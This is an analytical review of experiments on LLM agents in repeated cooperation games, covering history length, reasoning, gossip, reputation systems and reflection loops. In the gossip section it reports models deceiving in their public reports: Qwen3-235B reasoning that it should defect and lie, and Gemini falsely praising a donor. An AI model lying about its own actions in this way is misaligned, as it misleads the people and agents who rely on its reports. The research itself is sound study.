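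A second version, in the traveler's dilemma, filled the old rounds with a mixture of mutual cooperation and mutual defection, in proportions based on the models' actual play. With two real rounds left, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 3.1% of the time under the mixture and 41.8% under the purely cooperative record. Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 100% under both, which Liu and colleagues count as resistance. But it had cooperated in nearly every real round of that game, so a mixture based on its own play would have contained almost no defections.

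An invented record changes what a sensible player should believe about its partner. A partner who has defected in most of the last 80 rounds will probably defect in the next one. In the trust game, cooperating against a defector earns 2 points in one role and 0 in the other, while defecting earns 4. A model that defects after many real defections may therefore be responding correctly to the evidence. If it cooperates when given an invented record of a good partner, that doesn't show it was wrong to defect against the real one.

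This defence works better for a single round than for a whole game. Each round has a 99% chance of being followed by another, so players can expect 99 more on average. Returning to mutual cooperation would earn each player 6 more points a round, or nearly 600 in total if it lasted. Offering cooperation once would lose a player 2 or 4 points, so it would be worth trying even with a 1% chance of success. In one trace from the trust game, Gemma-3-12B considered such an offer in round 3, with two rounds visible. In round 256, with 80 visible, it wrote that no change was warranted "given the opponent's unwavering behavior". The opponent was a copy of the same model with the same kind of record, so each player's refusal to cooperate gave the other a reason to keep refusing.

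### A short record against a long one

To separate a player's response to its own record from its response to a changed partner, Liu and colleagues gave player 1 in the trust game a 2-round history and player 2 an 80-round history. Combined with the games in which both players had the same history, this gives four cases, again in percent:

| Model | Both see 2 | Sees 2, partner sees 80 | Sees 80, partner sees 2 | Both see 80 |
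|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2 | 38.0 | 17.7 | 9.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7 | 22.3 | 5.3 | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52.1 | 32.2 | 12.9 | 6.1 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.2 | 32.3 | 4.2 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8 | 40.7 | 30.5 | 34.8 |

For every model except Mistral-7B, lengthening a player's own record lowered its cooperation by 23 to 41 points compared with the first column, while lengthening only its partner's record lowered it by 6 to 20 points.

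The two roles in the trust game have different payoffs, and the player with the short record was always player 1, so some of the gap in this comparison could come from the role rather than the length of the record. Repeating the games with the records swapped would show whether it does.

The three-player public goods game avoids this problem because all its roles are alike. When one player with a short record joined two with long ones, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 37.7% of the time in the short-record seat and 5.0% in the long-record seats. Mistral-7B's rates were 70.6% and 48.8%. The gap was 5 percentage points for Gemma-3-12B and 1 point for Llama-4-Scout-17B, while Llama-3.3-70B almost always cooperated in every seat.

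Liu and colleagues also describe distrust as contagious, spreading from a single player with a long record to the whole group. But with Llama-4-Scout-17B, cooperation rose from 82.6% in groups of three short-record players to 88.7% with one long-record player and 90.1% with two. It fell, to 45.8%, only when all three had long records. These figures are noisy. For three GPT-OSS-20B players with long records, Liu and colleagues report 21.2% cooperation in this comparison and 5.2% in their main results.

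The researchers call the players with short records "forgivers" and those with long records "grudge-holders". The name "forgivers" is misleading. Cooperation may recover just as well when an older betrayal drops out of the record as when the model forgives it, but we learn little from this about how the model responds to a betrayal it can still see.

### Playing without written reasoning

In another experiment, the model was given the same rules and record but instructed to output only its move. With 80 visible rounds in the trust game, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 6.9% of decisions when it reasoned in writing and in 100.0% when it did not. The weights, payoffs and history length were the same, so the change in instructions caused the difference.

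This is also the most extreme result of the experiment. For each model, Liu and colleagues highlight the game in which reasoning reduced cooperation the most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at 80 rounds, removing the reasoning raised cooperation in 17, lowered it in 4 and left it at 100% in 7. The average cooperation rate rose from 50% to 60%. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation in the public goods game fell from 53.0% with reasoning to 0.0% without it.

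Reasoning therefore often makes the decline worse, but the decline can occur without it. When told to give only a move, GPT-OSS-120B fell in the trust game from 90.6% with two visible rounds to 1.6% with eighty, and GPT-OSS-20B fell in the prisoner's dilemma from 96.8% to 25.3%. These two cases are somewhat uncertain because OpenAI trained both models to reason before they answer. They may still have reasoned and only left the reasoning out of their answers.

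Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time, but its partner was a copy that also always cooperated, so the result doesn't show that the model forgives. The model may just continue whatever pattern is in the record, and Gemma-3-12B's 0.0% in the public goods game would fit that explanation too. A useful test would be to insert one defection into the perfect record and see whether the model keeps cooperating.

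In the results without reasoning, several models behaved very differently at a history length of 3 than at 2 or 5. Llama-3.3-70B, for example, cooperated 60.9% of the time in the trust game with three visible rounds, but 100.0% with two and with five. Many of the unusual figures are close to the results with reasoning at the same history length, so those runs may have used the reasoning prompt by mistake. The comparisons at 80 rounds don't depend on these figures.

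### Forward-looking words and forward-looking training

Liu and colleagues counted words in the reasoning to see what changes when cooperation falls. One list contained forward-looking terms such as "future", "signal" and "mutual benefit", and the other contained terms such as "risk", "punish" and "pattern". With 80 visible rounds, forward-looking terms made up 50% of all matches in the ten settings where cooperation had lasted, and 34% in the other eighteen. In a separate count, cooperative words declined much more than defensive words increased. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, cooperative words fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand as the number of visible rounds rose from 2 to 80, and defensive words also fell slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9.

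These counts can't show that a lack of forward-looking thought caused the defections. A model in a cooperative game will write about mutual benefit because the record contains it, and a model in a hostile game has less reason to. The word lists are also crude, since they count "consistently" as a backward-looking, risk-averse term, but Llama-4-Scout-17B used it in a printed trace to praise 80 rounds of unbroken cooperation.

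Liu and colleagues tested the cause more directly by training Mistral-7B on forward-looking reasoning. Unlike the other experiments, this one changes the model's weights, so it doesn't measure the effect of a scaffold. They collected reasoning from six models playing the public goods game, had Llama-3.3-70B score it for forward-looking content, coherence and use of the history, and kept 1,751 examples. They trained a small set of additional weights on these examples and merged them into Mistral-7B.

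With 80 visible rounds, cooperation rose from 50.3% to 99.9% in the public goods game. It also rose in the three games the training had not covered: from 85.3% to 100.0% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 34.8% to 100.0% in the trust game and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the traveler's dilemma. The traveler's dilemma result was less stable at some other history lengths, where 12% to 25% of runs collapsed into mutual undercutting.

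Liu and colleagues did not select the training examples by their final move, but 98% of the reasoning that passed their filter for forward-looking style ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned either to think ahead or just to cooperate. It did more than memorise an answer code, because the cooperative code was A0 in the training examples and is A3 in the traveler's dilemma. But a general tendency to cooperate would carry over to a new code as easily as thinking ahead would. Separating the two explanations would require a second model trained on equally cooperative examples without the forward-looking reasoning.

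No evidence yet shows that the trained model forgives. It played against copies of itself that cooperated nearly all the time, and an unconditional cooperator would have scored the same. A few games against a player that always defects would show whether the model still protects itself.

### One defection against GPT-4

In a much cleaner test of forgiveness, Akata and colleagues scripted an opponent to defect in the first round and cooperate in the other nine, whatever GPT-4 did. GPT-4 cooperated in round 1 and never again. It was less forgiving than tit-for-tat, which would have returned to cooperation in round 3.

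With payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, GPT-4 earned 90 points by defecting from round 2 onwards, while its opponent earned 10. Cooperating in those rounds would have given GPT-4 only 72 points and its opponent 82. Constant defection was also the equilibrium of this ten-round game, so one could argue that GPT-4 had simply worked this out.

GPT-4's other games make it unlikely that it was following the equilibrium. Against a player who always cooperated, it earned exactly 80 points, which requires cooperation in all ten rounds, including the last. A player following the equilibrium would have defected from the start. Akata and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did not change its play in the final round or when they varied the chance of another round. It behaved much more like a player who retaliates permanently, which happened to be profitable against this opponent.

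GPT-4 still did not forgive the opponent when Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options, the cover story and the length of the game. They then told GPT-4 that the opponent would defect once and otherwise cooperate. GPT-4 exploited this by defecting in every round, so a failure to recognise a cooperative partner doesn't explain its behaviour either.

GPT-4 did not forgive the defection under the original prompt, but the same model started cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that the other player could make mistakes. Akata and colleagues took the idea from research on people, who also forgive more readily when they know that others sometimes make mistakes. The change fits the theory of generous tit-for-tat, in which forgiveness is valuable because some defections are accidents. The remark about mistakes may also simply have worked as a hint to be lenient.

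Most of the models Liu and colleagues tested are newer than GPT-4, and not all of them behave like it. In the prisoner's dilemma with 80 visible rounds, Mistral-7B still cooperated 85.3% of the time, although nearly every full record must have contained defections. Two players who never forgave a defection could not have cooperated that often. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B kept cooperating in the public goods game despite occasional defections, and in one trace it described cooperating after a defection as a signal to the defector that cooperation was still possible. GPT-OSS-20B mostly stopped cooperating when its record was long. The comparison with GPT-4 is indirect because none of these models faced Akata and colleagues' scripted opponent. Neither experiment included the leading models of 2026.

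## Memory across partners, reputation and gossip

In most of the games so far, players faced the same opponents throughout, so they could retaliate against anyone who betrayed them. This allows cooperation through *direct reciprocity*, in which players help those who have helped them. Direct reciprocity breaks down when partners change after every round and never meet again. Cooperation then has to rest on *indirect reciprocity*, in which players help those who have helped others. Players therefore need to know how a new partner treated earlier ones, so the scaffold has to carry that information from one encounter to the next, usually to a different player.

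### Three places to keep a reputation

| Store | Who writes it | Who reads it | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private notes | Each agent | Only that agent | Its own encounters and its opinions of others |
| Public record of actions | The scaffold | Any future partner | Who cooperated and who defected |
| Gossip | An agent that saw the action | Other agents | A description and a judgment, either of which may be false |

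Private notes, public records and gossip are all forms of persistent memory, but they have different weaknesses. An agent's private notes don't help it deal with a stranger unless they include what it has heard from others. A public record is accurate but leaves out the reasons for an action. Gossip can include the reasons, but the gossiper may be mistaken or lying.

The usual test is the *donation game*, in which one player, the donor, can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. If the donor refuses, neither player gains or loses anything. In 1998, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund proposed *image scoring* for this game. A player's score rises by one with each donation and falls by one with each refusal, and donors help only recipients whose score is high enough.

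Image scoring has the well-known flaw of penalizing players for refusals that the rule itself requires. If Max refuses everyone, the rule requires Anna to refuse Max. Her score then falls, so Ben may refuse Anna, and someone else may then refuse Ben. Under a *standing* rule, which goes back to Robert Sugden, Ben also checks whom Anna refused. Because Max was in bad standing, refusing him doesn't count against her.

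Standing requires much more information. To judge Anna, Ben needs to know Max's standing, which depends on the standing of the people Max refused, and so on. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a strict version in which a player who defects against a partner in good standing falls into bad standing permanently. They prove that this version can sustain cooperation, but their proof assumes that players have complete records of each partner, of that partner's earlier partners, and so on back to the start. Gossip could shorten this chain, because Max's earlier victims can warn Anna and Ben about him.

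### When helping a stranger pays

Suppose donors help everyone except those they know to have refused someone, and a donor knows the recipient's reputation with probability q. A player who always helps pays c as a donor and receives b as a recipient. A player who never helps pays nothing and still receives b from donors who don't know, which happens with probability 1 − q. Over one turn in each role, helping is better if

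b − c > (1 − q)b, that is, if q > c/b.

If helping costs 1 point and gives 5, the chance that a donor knows the recipient's reputation has to exceed 20%.

This calculation treats future points as equal to present ones. Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, assume instead that everyone learns of every refusal but that a player counts each later encounter at only γ times the value of the one before. Players alternate between the two roles. A donor who helps, and keeps helping, earns

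−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses earns 0 from then on, because nobody helps that player again. A donor therefore does at least as well by helping if γ ≥ c/b. If both complications apply, the condition becomes γq ≥ c/b.

These formulas describe why a donor should care about its own reputation, but they assume that other donors act on the reputations they see. Memory therefore both informs agents about others and gives them a reason to care how others will remember them. An agent could respond to one effect without the other, for example by shunning known defectors while doing nothing to protect its own reputation. Comparing games with and without a reputation system doesn't separate the two effects, because the system introduces both at once.

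### Donor games across generations

*Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) reports an early experiment in which groups of agents played a donation game over several generations. The agents that had earned the most survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The scaffold carried over advice on how to play as well as information about particular players. Each group ran on copies of a single model. Under the same scaffold, groups running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest average final scores, followed by those running on Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o.

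The experiment is better evidence that models differ than that reputation works. Tewolde and colleagues point out that agents could see only the last round played by their partner and by that partner's earlier partners. The games also had a fixed length, so constant defection was the equilibrium. Zhu and colleagues add that the results depended on favourable starting conditions.

### Nine agents and a public log

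Zhu and colleagues tested whether self-interested agents would cooperate when gossip made it worthwhile. Nine agents using the same model played 36 rounds of the donation game with a cost of 1, a benefit of 5 and γ = 0.99. Each round paired one donor with one recipient, and no pair met twice. Each agent played each role four times. The prompt described the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational.

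With gossip switched on, a round ran as follows:

1. The donor read its own past encounters and a log of every message so far, together with a notice that the recipient would publish a message about its choice.
2. The donor helped or refused. Only the recipient saw this.
3. The recipient chose one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and wrote a message of fewer than 150 words about the donor.
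4. The scaffold added the message to the log, which all nine agents could read from then on.

Without gossip, the agents sent no messages, and the donor's prompt stated that nobody else would observe its action. The agents also wrote reflections on their play, which the next section discusses.

Some games had an announced length of 36 rounds, and others were described as endless. When the length is known, constant defection is the only equilibrium consistent with rational play in every later round, even with gossip, for the same reason as in the prisoner's dilemma. The same is true of endless games without gossip, because no future partner will learn what the donor did. In endless games with gossip, constant defection is still an equilibrium, but so is cooperation if γ is at least 1/5.

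The table gives cooperation rates in percent, averaged over five runs. The last two columns come from endless games with lower values of γ.

| Model | Endless, no gossip | Endless, gossip | 36 rounds announced, gossip | Gossip, γ = 0.5 | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 0 | 94 | 0 | 90 | 27 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 62 | 50 |
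| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 1 | 24 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 65 | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 0 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 36 | 4 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 97 | 1 |

Gossip raised cooperation in the endless game for every model. The averages for Gemini, Kimi and Qwen vary a lot between runs, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points.

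### A reason to care about being remembered

With thinking switched on, DeepSeek-V3.1 always helped in games with gossip and never helped in games without it. In the games with gossip, it helped even on the first donation, when the log was still empty and the donor knew nothing about anyone, so information about others can't explain that choice. The donor must have been responding to the rest of the prompt, which included a notice that the recipient would publish a message and that future agents might act on it.

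Games with a known end provide a second test, because a good reputation should be worthless to rational players there, even though the agents could write and read the same messages as in the endless game. Five of the eight configurations that had cooperated in 60% to 100% of decisions in the endless game stopped cooperating altogether when the end was known, and o4-mini fell to 2%. However, the main prompts also included advice on finding an equilibrium, which for games of known length was to reason backwards from the last round. Zhu and colleagues tested the agents without this advice only in the endless game, where DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini both cooperated in 100% of decisions. These two didn't need the advice to cooperate, but they may have needed it to defect when the end was known.

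Changing γ is the cleanest test because it changes only how much the future counts, not the messages or the rules. With c/b at 0.2, cooperation can in theory be sustained when γ is 0.99 or 0.5, but not when it is 0.1. The cooperation rates for o4-mini were 98%, 97% and 1%, almost exactly as predicted. For DeepSeek with thinking on, they were 100%, 80% and 0%. In one explanation at γ = 0.5, DeepSeek put the value of cooperating at about 2 and of defecting at about −0.333. The first number matches the formula above. The second is the value of refusing once and then continuing to help others while receiving nothing. Refusing forever would be a better way to defect, but it would earn 0, so cooperating is still worth more.

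Other models don't fit this account. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in every decision at γ = 0.1, where helping loses points, and in 96% of decisions when it knew when the game would end. In the game of known length, gossip raised Llama 4 Maverick's cooperation from 0% to 54%, although the gossip gave rational players no reason to help. Perhaps Llama took the praise and criticism in the messages as a sign that cooperation was expected. Its cooperation in the endless game also makes little sense as a response to incentives, since it was lower at γ = 0.5 than at 0.1.

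Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning models respond to incentives while chat models often cooperate too much. The two DeepSeek rows are the best evidence for this because they compare one model with and without thinking. Thinking made little difference where incentives favored cooperation, but lowered cooperation from 27% to 0% where they didn't. The broader contrast between reasoning and chat models is less convincing because Kimi, which Zhu and colleagues count as a reasoning model, still cooperated about half the time at γ = 0.1.

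The endless game also has to stop after 36 rounds if no pair may meet twice, because nine agents form only 36 pairs. The rules in the prompt don't include the number of agents, but a model could in principle have counted the names in the log.

The same models also behave differently when the task changes. In a version where both players choose at once, Llama 4 Maverick cooperated only 17% of the time with gossip. Zhu and colleagues also built a market in which sellers chose between high and low quality and buyers wrote public reviews. Reviews raised the share of high-quality products from 11% to 99% for DeepSeek with thinking on, but only from 0% to 13% for GPT-4o Mini, which had helped almost unconditionally in the donation game.

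### Information about others

To test whether agents use the gossip they read, Zhu and colleagues added a greedy agent that always refused to help and never wrote messages. The other agents helped it less and less as its refusals accumulated. No pair met twice, so donors could learn about those refusals only through gossip. This separates gossip's effect as information from its effect as an incentive, because donors' own reputations were at stake with every recipient, yet they treated the greedy agent worse.

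The group also held up in most cases against two agents that always defected, praised each other and made false accusations. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the other agents checking gossip against their own experience. Because no pair meets twice, such checks can work only indirectly. An agent can notice that someone has lied about an encounter it took part in, and then distrust that gossiper's other messages.

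Models also sent false messages when no liars had been planted. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite publicly thanked a donor for cooperating when the donor had refused. In Zhu and colleagues' equilibrium, recipients report truthfully but gain nothing by it, because their messages don't affect their own later payoffs. When donors could also publish reports about themselves, Qwen3-235B-Instruct stopped helping altogether and reported its actions truthfully only 36% of the time. DeepSeek with thinking on still always helped and told the truth.

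Zhu and colleagues then replaced the messages with a single digit, 0 or 1. When nobody explained the digits, o4-mini's cooperation fell from 98% to 20% and Llama's from 94% to 10%. Telling all agents that 1 meant approval and 0 a warning raised o4-mini's cooperation to 99% and Llama's to 81%. A record is therefore of little use unless its readers agree on what it means, and a good record is worth having only if agents expect that agreement.

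Zhu and colleagues go further and argue that digits can't replace written judgments even when everyone knows what the digits mean. Four models cooperated 13 to 33 percentage points less with explained digits than with messages. But with five runs each, results varied so much between runs that none of the four differences is clearly bigger than chance would produce. DeepSeek in both modes, GPT-4o Mini and o4-mini cooperated at least 99% of the time with the explained digits.

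### Written opinions and a choice of partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) rely more on private notes. After an encounter, each agent in their system, RepuNet, writes an opinion of its partner, for example that James puts his own interests first, and gives it a score from −1 to 1. The agent also writes down how it thinks others see it. An agent that is satisfied or dissatisfied with an encounter can gossip to another agent, which then revises its own notes. Agents use their notes to decide whether to stay linked to another agent for future encounters.

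Twenty agents running on GPT-4o Mini started without any links, some with instructions to be prosocial and others to be self-interested. They faced three situations:

- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- **Energy saving.** Agents decided whether to join a voluntary programme that benefits everyone but is inconvenient for participants.
- **Investment.** A trustee proposed how to divide the returns on an investment and could break the agreement after receiving the money.

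Ren and colleagues removed the parts of the system separately and together. The table shows the percentage of cooperative behaviour over the last five rounds.

| Version | Prisoner's dilemma | Energy saving | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 93 | 85 | 98 |
| Written reputations, no gossip | 90 | 81 | 96 |
| Gossip, no written reputations | 46 | 29 | 26 |
| Neither | 9 | 19 | 17 |

Ren and colleagues write that cooperation fell below 20% when they removed either the reputations or the whole system. Their figures show a drop that large only when they removed the whole system. With gossip but no written reputations, results varied widely between runs, by 21 percentage points either way in the prisoner's dilemma and 34 in the investment game.

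Gossip added 2 to 4 points when agents kept written reputations, but 9 to 37 points when they didn't. One likely reason is that agents with written reputations already knew enough about the others. The gossip also contained few warnings. In the energy-saving situation, about 90% of it was positive.

The agents in the last row still had an ordinary memory module that stored what they had perceived, but they lacked the step that turns those events into opinions of particular agents. The results therefore suggest that storing past events isn't enough, and that a model may need a prompt to evaluate them.

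The experiment can't separate the effect of information from the effect of incentives, because reputation also determined who played with whom. Cooperative agents formed clusters and cut off those with bad reputations. If the isolated agents played less often, the cooperation rate could have risen without any agent changing its behaviour. If they played as often but only with strangers, the threat of exclusion may have mattered more. Repeating the experiment with the same notes but randomly assigned partners would help separate these effects.

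The choice of model adds to the doubt. In Zhu and colleagues' donation games, GPT-4o Mini cooperated almost all the time when gossip was available, whether or not this was in its interest. RepuNet's effect may depend on the same tendency. Ren and colleagues also tested the system's robustness with three other models, but the ablations in the table use only GPT-4o Mini.

### The same models with fixed and changing partners

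The most direct comparison of direct and indirect reciprocity comes from Tewolde and colleagues. They used the same four games as Liu and colleagues, with the same relative payoffs, and two of the researchers worked on both papers. The six players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two configurations of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. They played against each other as well as against copies of themselves, under six arrangements:

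- **Single round.** Players meet once, with no record.
- **Repetition.** The same players meet again and see their last three rounds together.
- **Simple reputation.** Partners change every round, and each player sees what its new partner did, and what was done to that partner, in the last three rounds.
- **Extended reputation.** Players also see the records of the partner's earlier partners, and of those players' partners.
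- **Mediation.** Players can hand their decision to a program whose rules they know in advance. It might cooperate on everyone's behalf if all delegate, and otherwise defect for those who did.
- **Contract.** Players can agree to payments that depend on their actions, such as a reward for anyone who cooperates.

In the repetition and reputation arrangements, the prompt gave an 80% chance of another round. In the last two arrangements, the players themselves proposed mediators or contracts and voted on them.

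The table rescales the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report so that 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 100 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. In the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, each act of cooperation adds the same amount to the group's total payoff, so the figures for those two games are also average cooperation rates in percent, weighted toward earlier rounds in repeated play.

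| Arrangement | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single round | 10 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 7.2 |
| Repetition | 77 | 33 | 36 | 89 | 58.7 |
| Simple reputation | 41 | 17 | 4 | 67 | 32.1 |
| Extended reputation | 36 | 10 | 2 | 43 | 22.7 |
| Mediation | 83 | 47 | 67 | 81 | 69.5 |
| Contract | 84 | 88 | 71 | 78 | 80.1 |

Changing partners cut the average from 58.7 to 32.1, although players could still see three rounds of their partner's past. In the traveler's dilemma, simple reputation did no better than a single round. In theory, cooperation can be an equilibrium under all five arrangements other than the single round, so the existence of a cooperative equilibrium doesn't determine whether models will play it.

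The results for mediation and contracts show that these models can reach cooperative outcomes with strangers. Neither depends on memory of earlier behaviour, because each makes the consequences of defecting binding within the round. The models seem to have difficulty building trust from a partner's record.

The models' ranking also changed with the arrangement. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned the most under repetition (65 on the converted scale) and the least under simple reputation (20). Qwen3-30B went from second-lowest to highest. These are individual payoffs against a mixture of opponents, so Qwen may have done well by exploiting others rather than cooperating.

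Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to the models that earned more, with each model's weights unchanged. The average payoff rose from 58.7 to 99.2 under repetition and reached almost exactly 100 under mediation and contracts. Without any of these arrangements, it fell to 2.1. They couldn't run the simulation for reputation, because a model's result in that setting can't be traced to a fixed pairing.

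### More information, less cooperation

Payoffs were lower with the extended records in all four games, although these records let a player recognise a justified refusal and so should have helped if standing rules are better than image scoring. The gap is clear in the trust game and the public goods game, but small compared with the variation between runs in the other two. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that the extra information, or the way their prompts presented it, did more harm than good. They add that people also often judge reputations by simple rules. In addition, the proof that standing works requires complete records, whereas the players saw only three rounds.

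Models used bad reputations more readily than good ones. Players defected 80% to 100% of the time against partners who had defected in the previous round. But they cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. That comparison is somewhat biased against the reputation system, since players lacked a record only in round 1, before anyone had been exploited. Even so, a good reputation seems to have earned these players little, which weakens the reason to protect one.

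In the first round of the public goods game and the traveler's dilemma with reputation, the models other than the two Gemini configurations also defected in 50% to 100% of cases. The records were empty then, so the models could not have been reacting to a partner's bad record. Either they predicted too little gain from a good reputation to justify cooperating, or they did not take reputation into account. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B also often defected at the start of these two games when playing repeatedly with the same partner, so the prospect of changing partners can't be the whole explanation.

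Tewolde and colleagues also varied the chance of another round in the prisoner's dilemma between 70%, 80% and 90%. A higher chance should make a reputation more valuable, but with reputation systems the models tended to cooperate less as the chance rose. This looks like the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues found, but they had lowered γ from well above the threshold, c/b, to below it, and o4-mini and DeepSeek with thinking on stopped cooperating once it was below. In Tewolde and colleagues' game, a player who cooperates gives up 1 point and the other player gains 2, so the threshold is 1/2 and all three chances are well above it. Theory permits cooperation at all three but doesn't predict how often players will choose it.

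## Agents that review their own play

In Ren and colleagues' experiment, a stored record of events did little to improve cooperation until the scaffold also had the agents write opinions of each other based on those events. This is a simple *reflection loop*, in which a model reviews what has happened, writes down conclusions, and rereads them before later moves. Reflection loops can help a great deal, but researchers often test them only as part of a larger system, so it is hard to say how much the loop itself contributes.

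### How a result becomes a lesson

A full loop has five steps:

1. The model reads the prompt, which includes any lessons it wrote earlier, and chooses a move.
2. The scaffold returns the result, usually the other player's move and the points.
3. The scaffold shows the model the record and asks what went well or badly and what to do differently.
4. The scaffold stores the answer, either next to earlier lessons or in place of them.
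5. The scaffold prints the stored lesson in the next prompt.

A lesson remains available after the call that produced it, unlike the reasoning a model does before a move. A raw history of moves and points also remains available, but the model has to interpret it again every time and may reach a different conclusion one round later. A lesson already contains an interpretation, which saves the model that work, but any mistake in it lasts as long as the lesson does.

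In an invented example, an agent sees the last two rounds of a prisoner's dilemma and one stored lesson. Its partner plays tit-for-tat but defects by mistake in round 3, and the agent then writes, "The partner cannot be trusted. Always defect."

| Round | Agent | Partner | Rounds the agent can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cooperates | cooperates | none |
| 2 | cooperates | cooperates | 1 |
| 3 | cooperates | defects by mistake | 1 and 2 |
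| 4 | defects | cooperates | 2 and 3 |
| 5 | defects | defects | 3 and 4 |
| 6 | defects | defects | 4 and 5 |
| 7 | defects | defects | 5 and 6 |

In rounds 5 and 6, the agent can see that its partner went back to cooperating in round 4, but it follows the lesson anyway. From round 7 on, it sees only mutual defection. The agent caused this itself, but at its next review the record will seem to confirm the lesson. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, it earns 27 points over 20 rounds, compared with the 57 it would have earned if it had overlooked the mistake.

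Without the stored lesson, the same model might still have defected in round 4, but it would have had to decide again in rounds 5 and 6, when it could see that the partner had cooperated. A complete raw record would also have helped, because it would have shown the partner's three cooperative moves alongside the one defection. A more careful lesson would have helped too, such as "The partner defected once, in round 3, and cooperated before and after."

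### The gossip game without reflection

Zhu and colleagues ran the clearest comparison of play with and without a reflection step, using their endless donation game with public gossip. In the normal version, each agent saved its reflections to memory. In the other, agents acted only on their current observations and the messages so far. The table gives cooperation rates in percent, averaged over five runs.

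| Model | With reflection | Without reflection |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking on | 100 | 100 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 97 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73 | 0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking off | 94 | 99 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 98 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 100 |

DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini did not need the loop. Both reason at length before every answer, so they can work out the value of a good reputation from the prompt each time. Kimi and Qwen stopped helping altogether. Zhu and colleagues conclude that strong reasoners can do without the loop, while weaker ones need it to avoid permanent defection.

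This explanation fits the first four rows better than the last four. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated much more without reflection, but its result with reflection varied so widely between runs that the difference could be due to chance. Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek with thinking off also cooperated slightly more without it. So a model that reasons less doesn't always need the loop to cooperate.

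Without reflection, all eight configurations either never cooperated or did so at least 97% of the time. With reflection, five cooperated between 60% and 94% of the time. Perhaps each model has a default move in this game, and reflection sometimes leads it away from that move, whether the default is to help or not. Liu and colleagues saw some similar jumps to 0% or 100% when they removed written reasoning. If this is right, the chat models' high cooperation rates without reflection may come from habit rather than an understanding of reputation. Repeating the test with future rewards discounted so heavily that helping is no longer worthwhile would show whether these models stop helping.

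Qwen's runs with reflection also varied widely, which the averages don't show. The standard error was 24 percentage points, about as large as five runs can produce, so some groups must have cooperated almost fully and others hardly at all. Both outcomes are equilibria of this game, and reflection made cooperation possible for Qwen without guaranteeing it.

The test may not isolate the effect of stored reflections, because the model wrote each reflection in the same reply as its move, as a short justification that came first. Zhu and colleagues describe removing "reflective memory" but don't specify whether that included the justification. If it did, most of the models also lost their only chance to reason in writing before they moved. DeepSeek with thinking on and o4-mini would still have had their built-in reasoning, which would explain why nothing changed for them.

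In the published procedure, an agent reflects after it has chosen but before it receives its reward, so it stores something closer to a reason for its move than a lesson from the result. These reasons can be poor. In the version where donors could also report on themselves, Qwen argued in the first round that no punishment was credible because no history existed yet, and that it should defect and lie about it, even though it had noted a few lines earlier that the recipient would report the defection truthfully.

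### Past moves, graded moves and rules

The gossip test compares reflection with no reflection, so it doesn't show whether a written lesson is better than a well-organised record of past play. Rada and Lisý (2026) made that comparison in tic-tac-toe in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*. GPT-5 nano, a small OpenAI model, played against a program that never makes a mistake, so a draw was the best possible result.

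All versions retrieved similar positions from earlier games before each move, but they stored different things about them:

- **Past moves.** The scaffold labelled every move with the final result of its game. A good move in a lost game therefore counted as bad.
- **Past moves with reflection.** After each game, the model graded every move separately for how sound it was at the time and whether it helped or hurt the outcome.
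- **Reflection and rules.** After every 20 games, the model also condensed the graded moves into a short set of general rules. Each new set replaced the old one, so the model could drop a rule that later games had contradicted.

After 100 learning games, the version with the plain record drew 81.8% of its games, the version with graded moves drew 82.6%, and the version that also had rules drew 86.8%, averaged over ten runs. The gain of less than one percentage point from grading could easily be chance. The further four-point gain from adding rules is also modest, and Rada and Lisý report p = 0.039 for it, from a test that assumes rules could only help.

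The rules may have helped because they apply to positions the agent has never seen, whereas a graded move is useful only when a similar position comes up again. They may also have been fairly easy to get right. A perfect tic-tac-toe player doesn't change its play in response to what the agent has learned, so a rule that is true after game 20 is still true after game 100. By contrast, lessons about a partner in a repeated prisoner's dilemma can become false, sometimes because the agent has acted on them.

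### Lessons from trade deals

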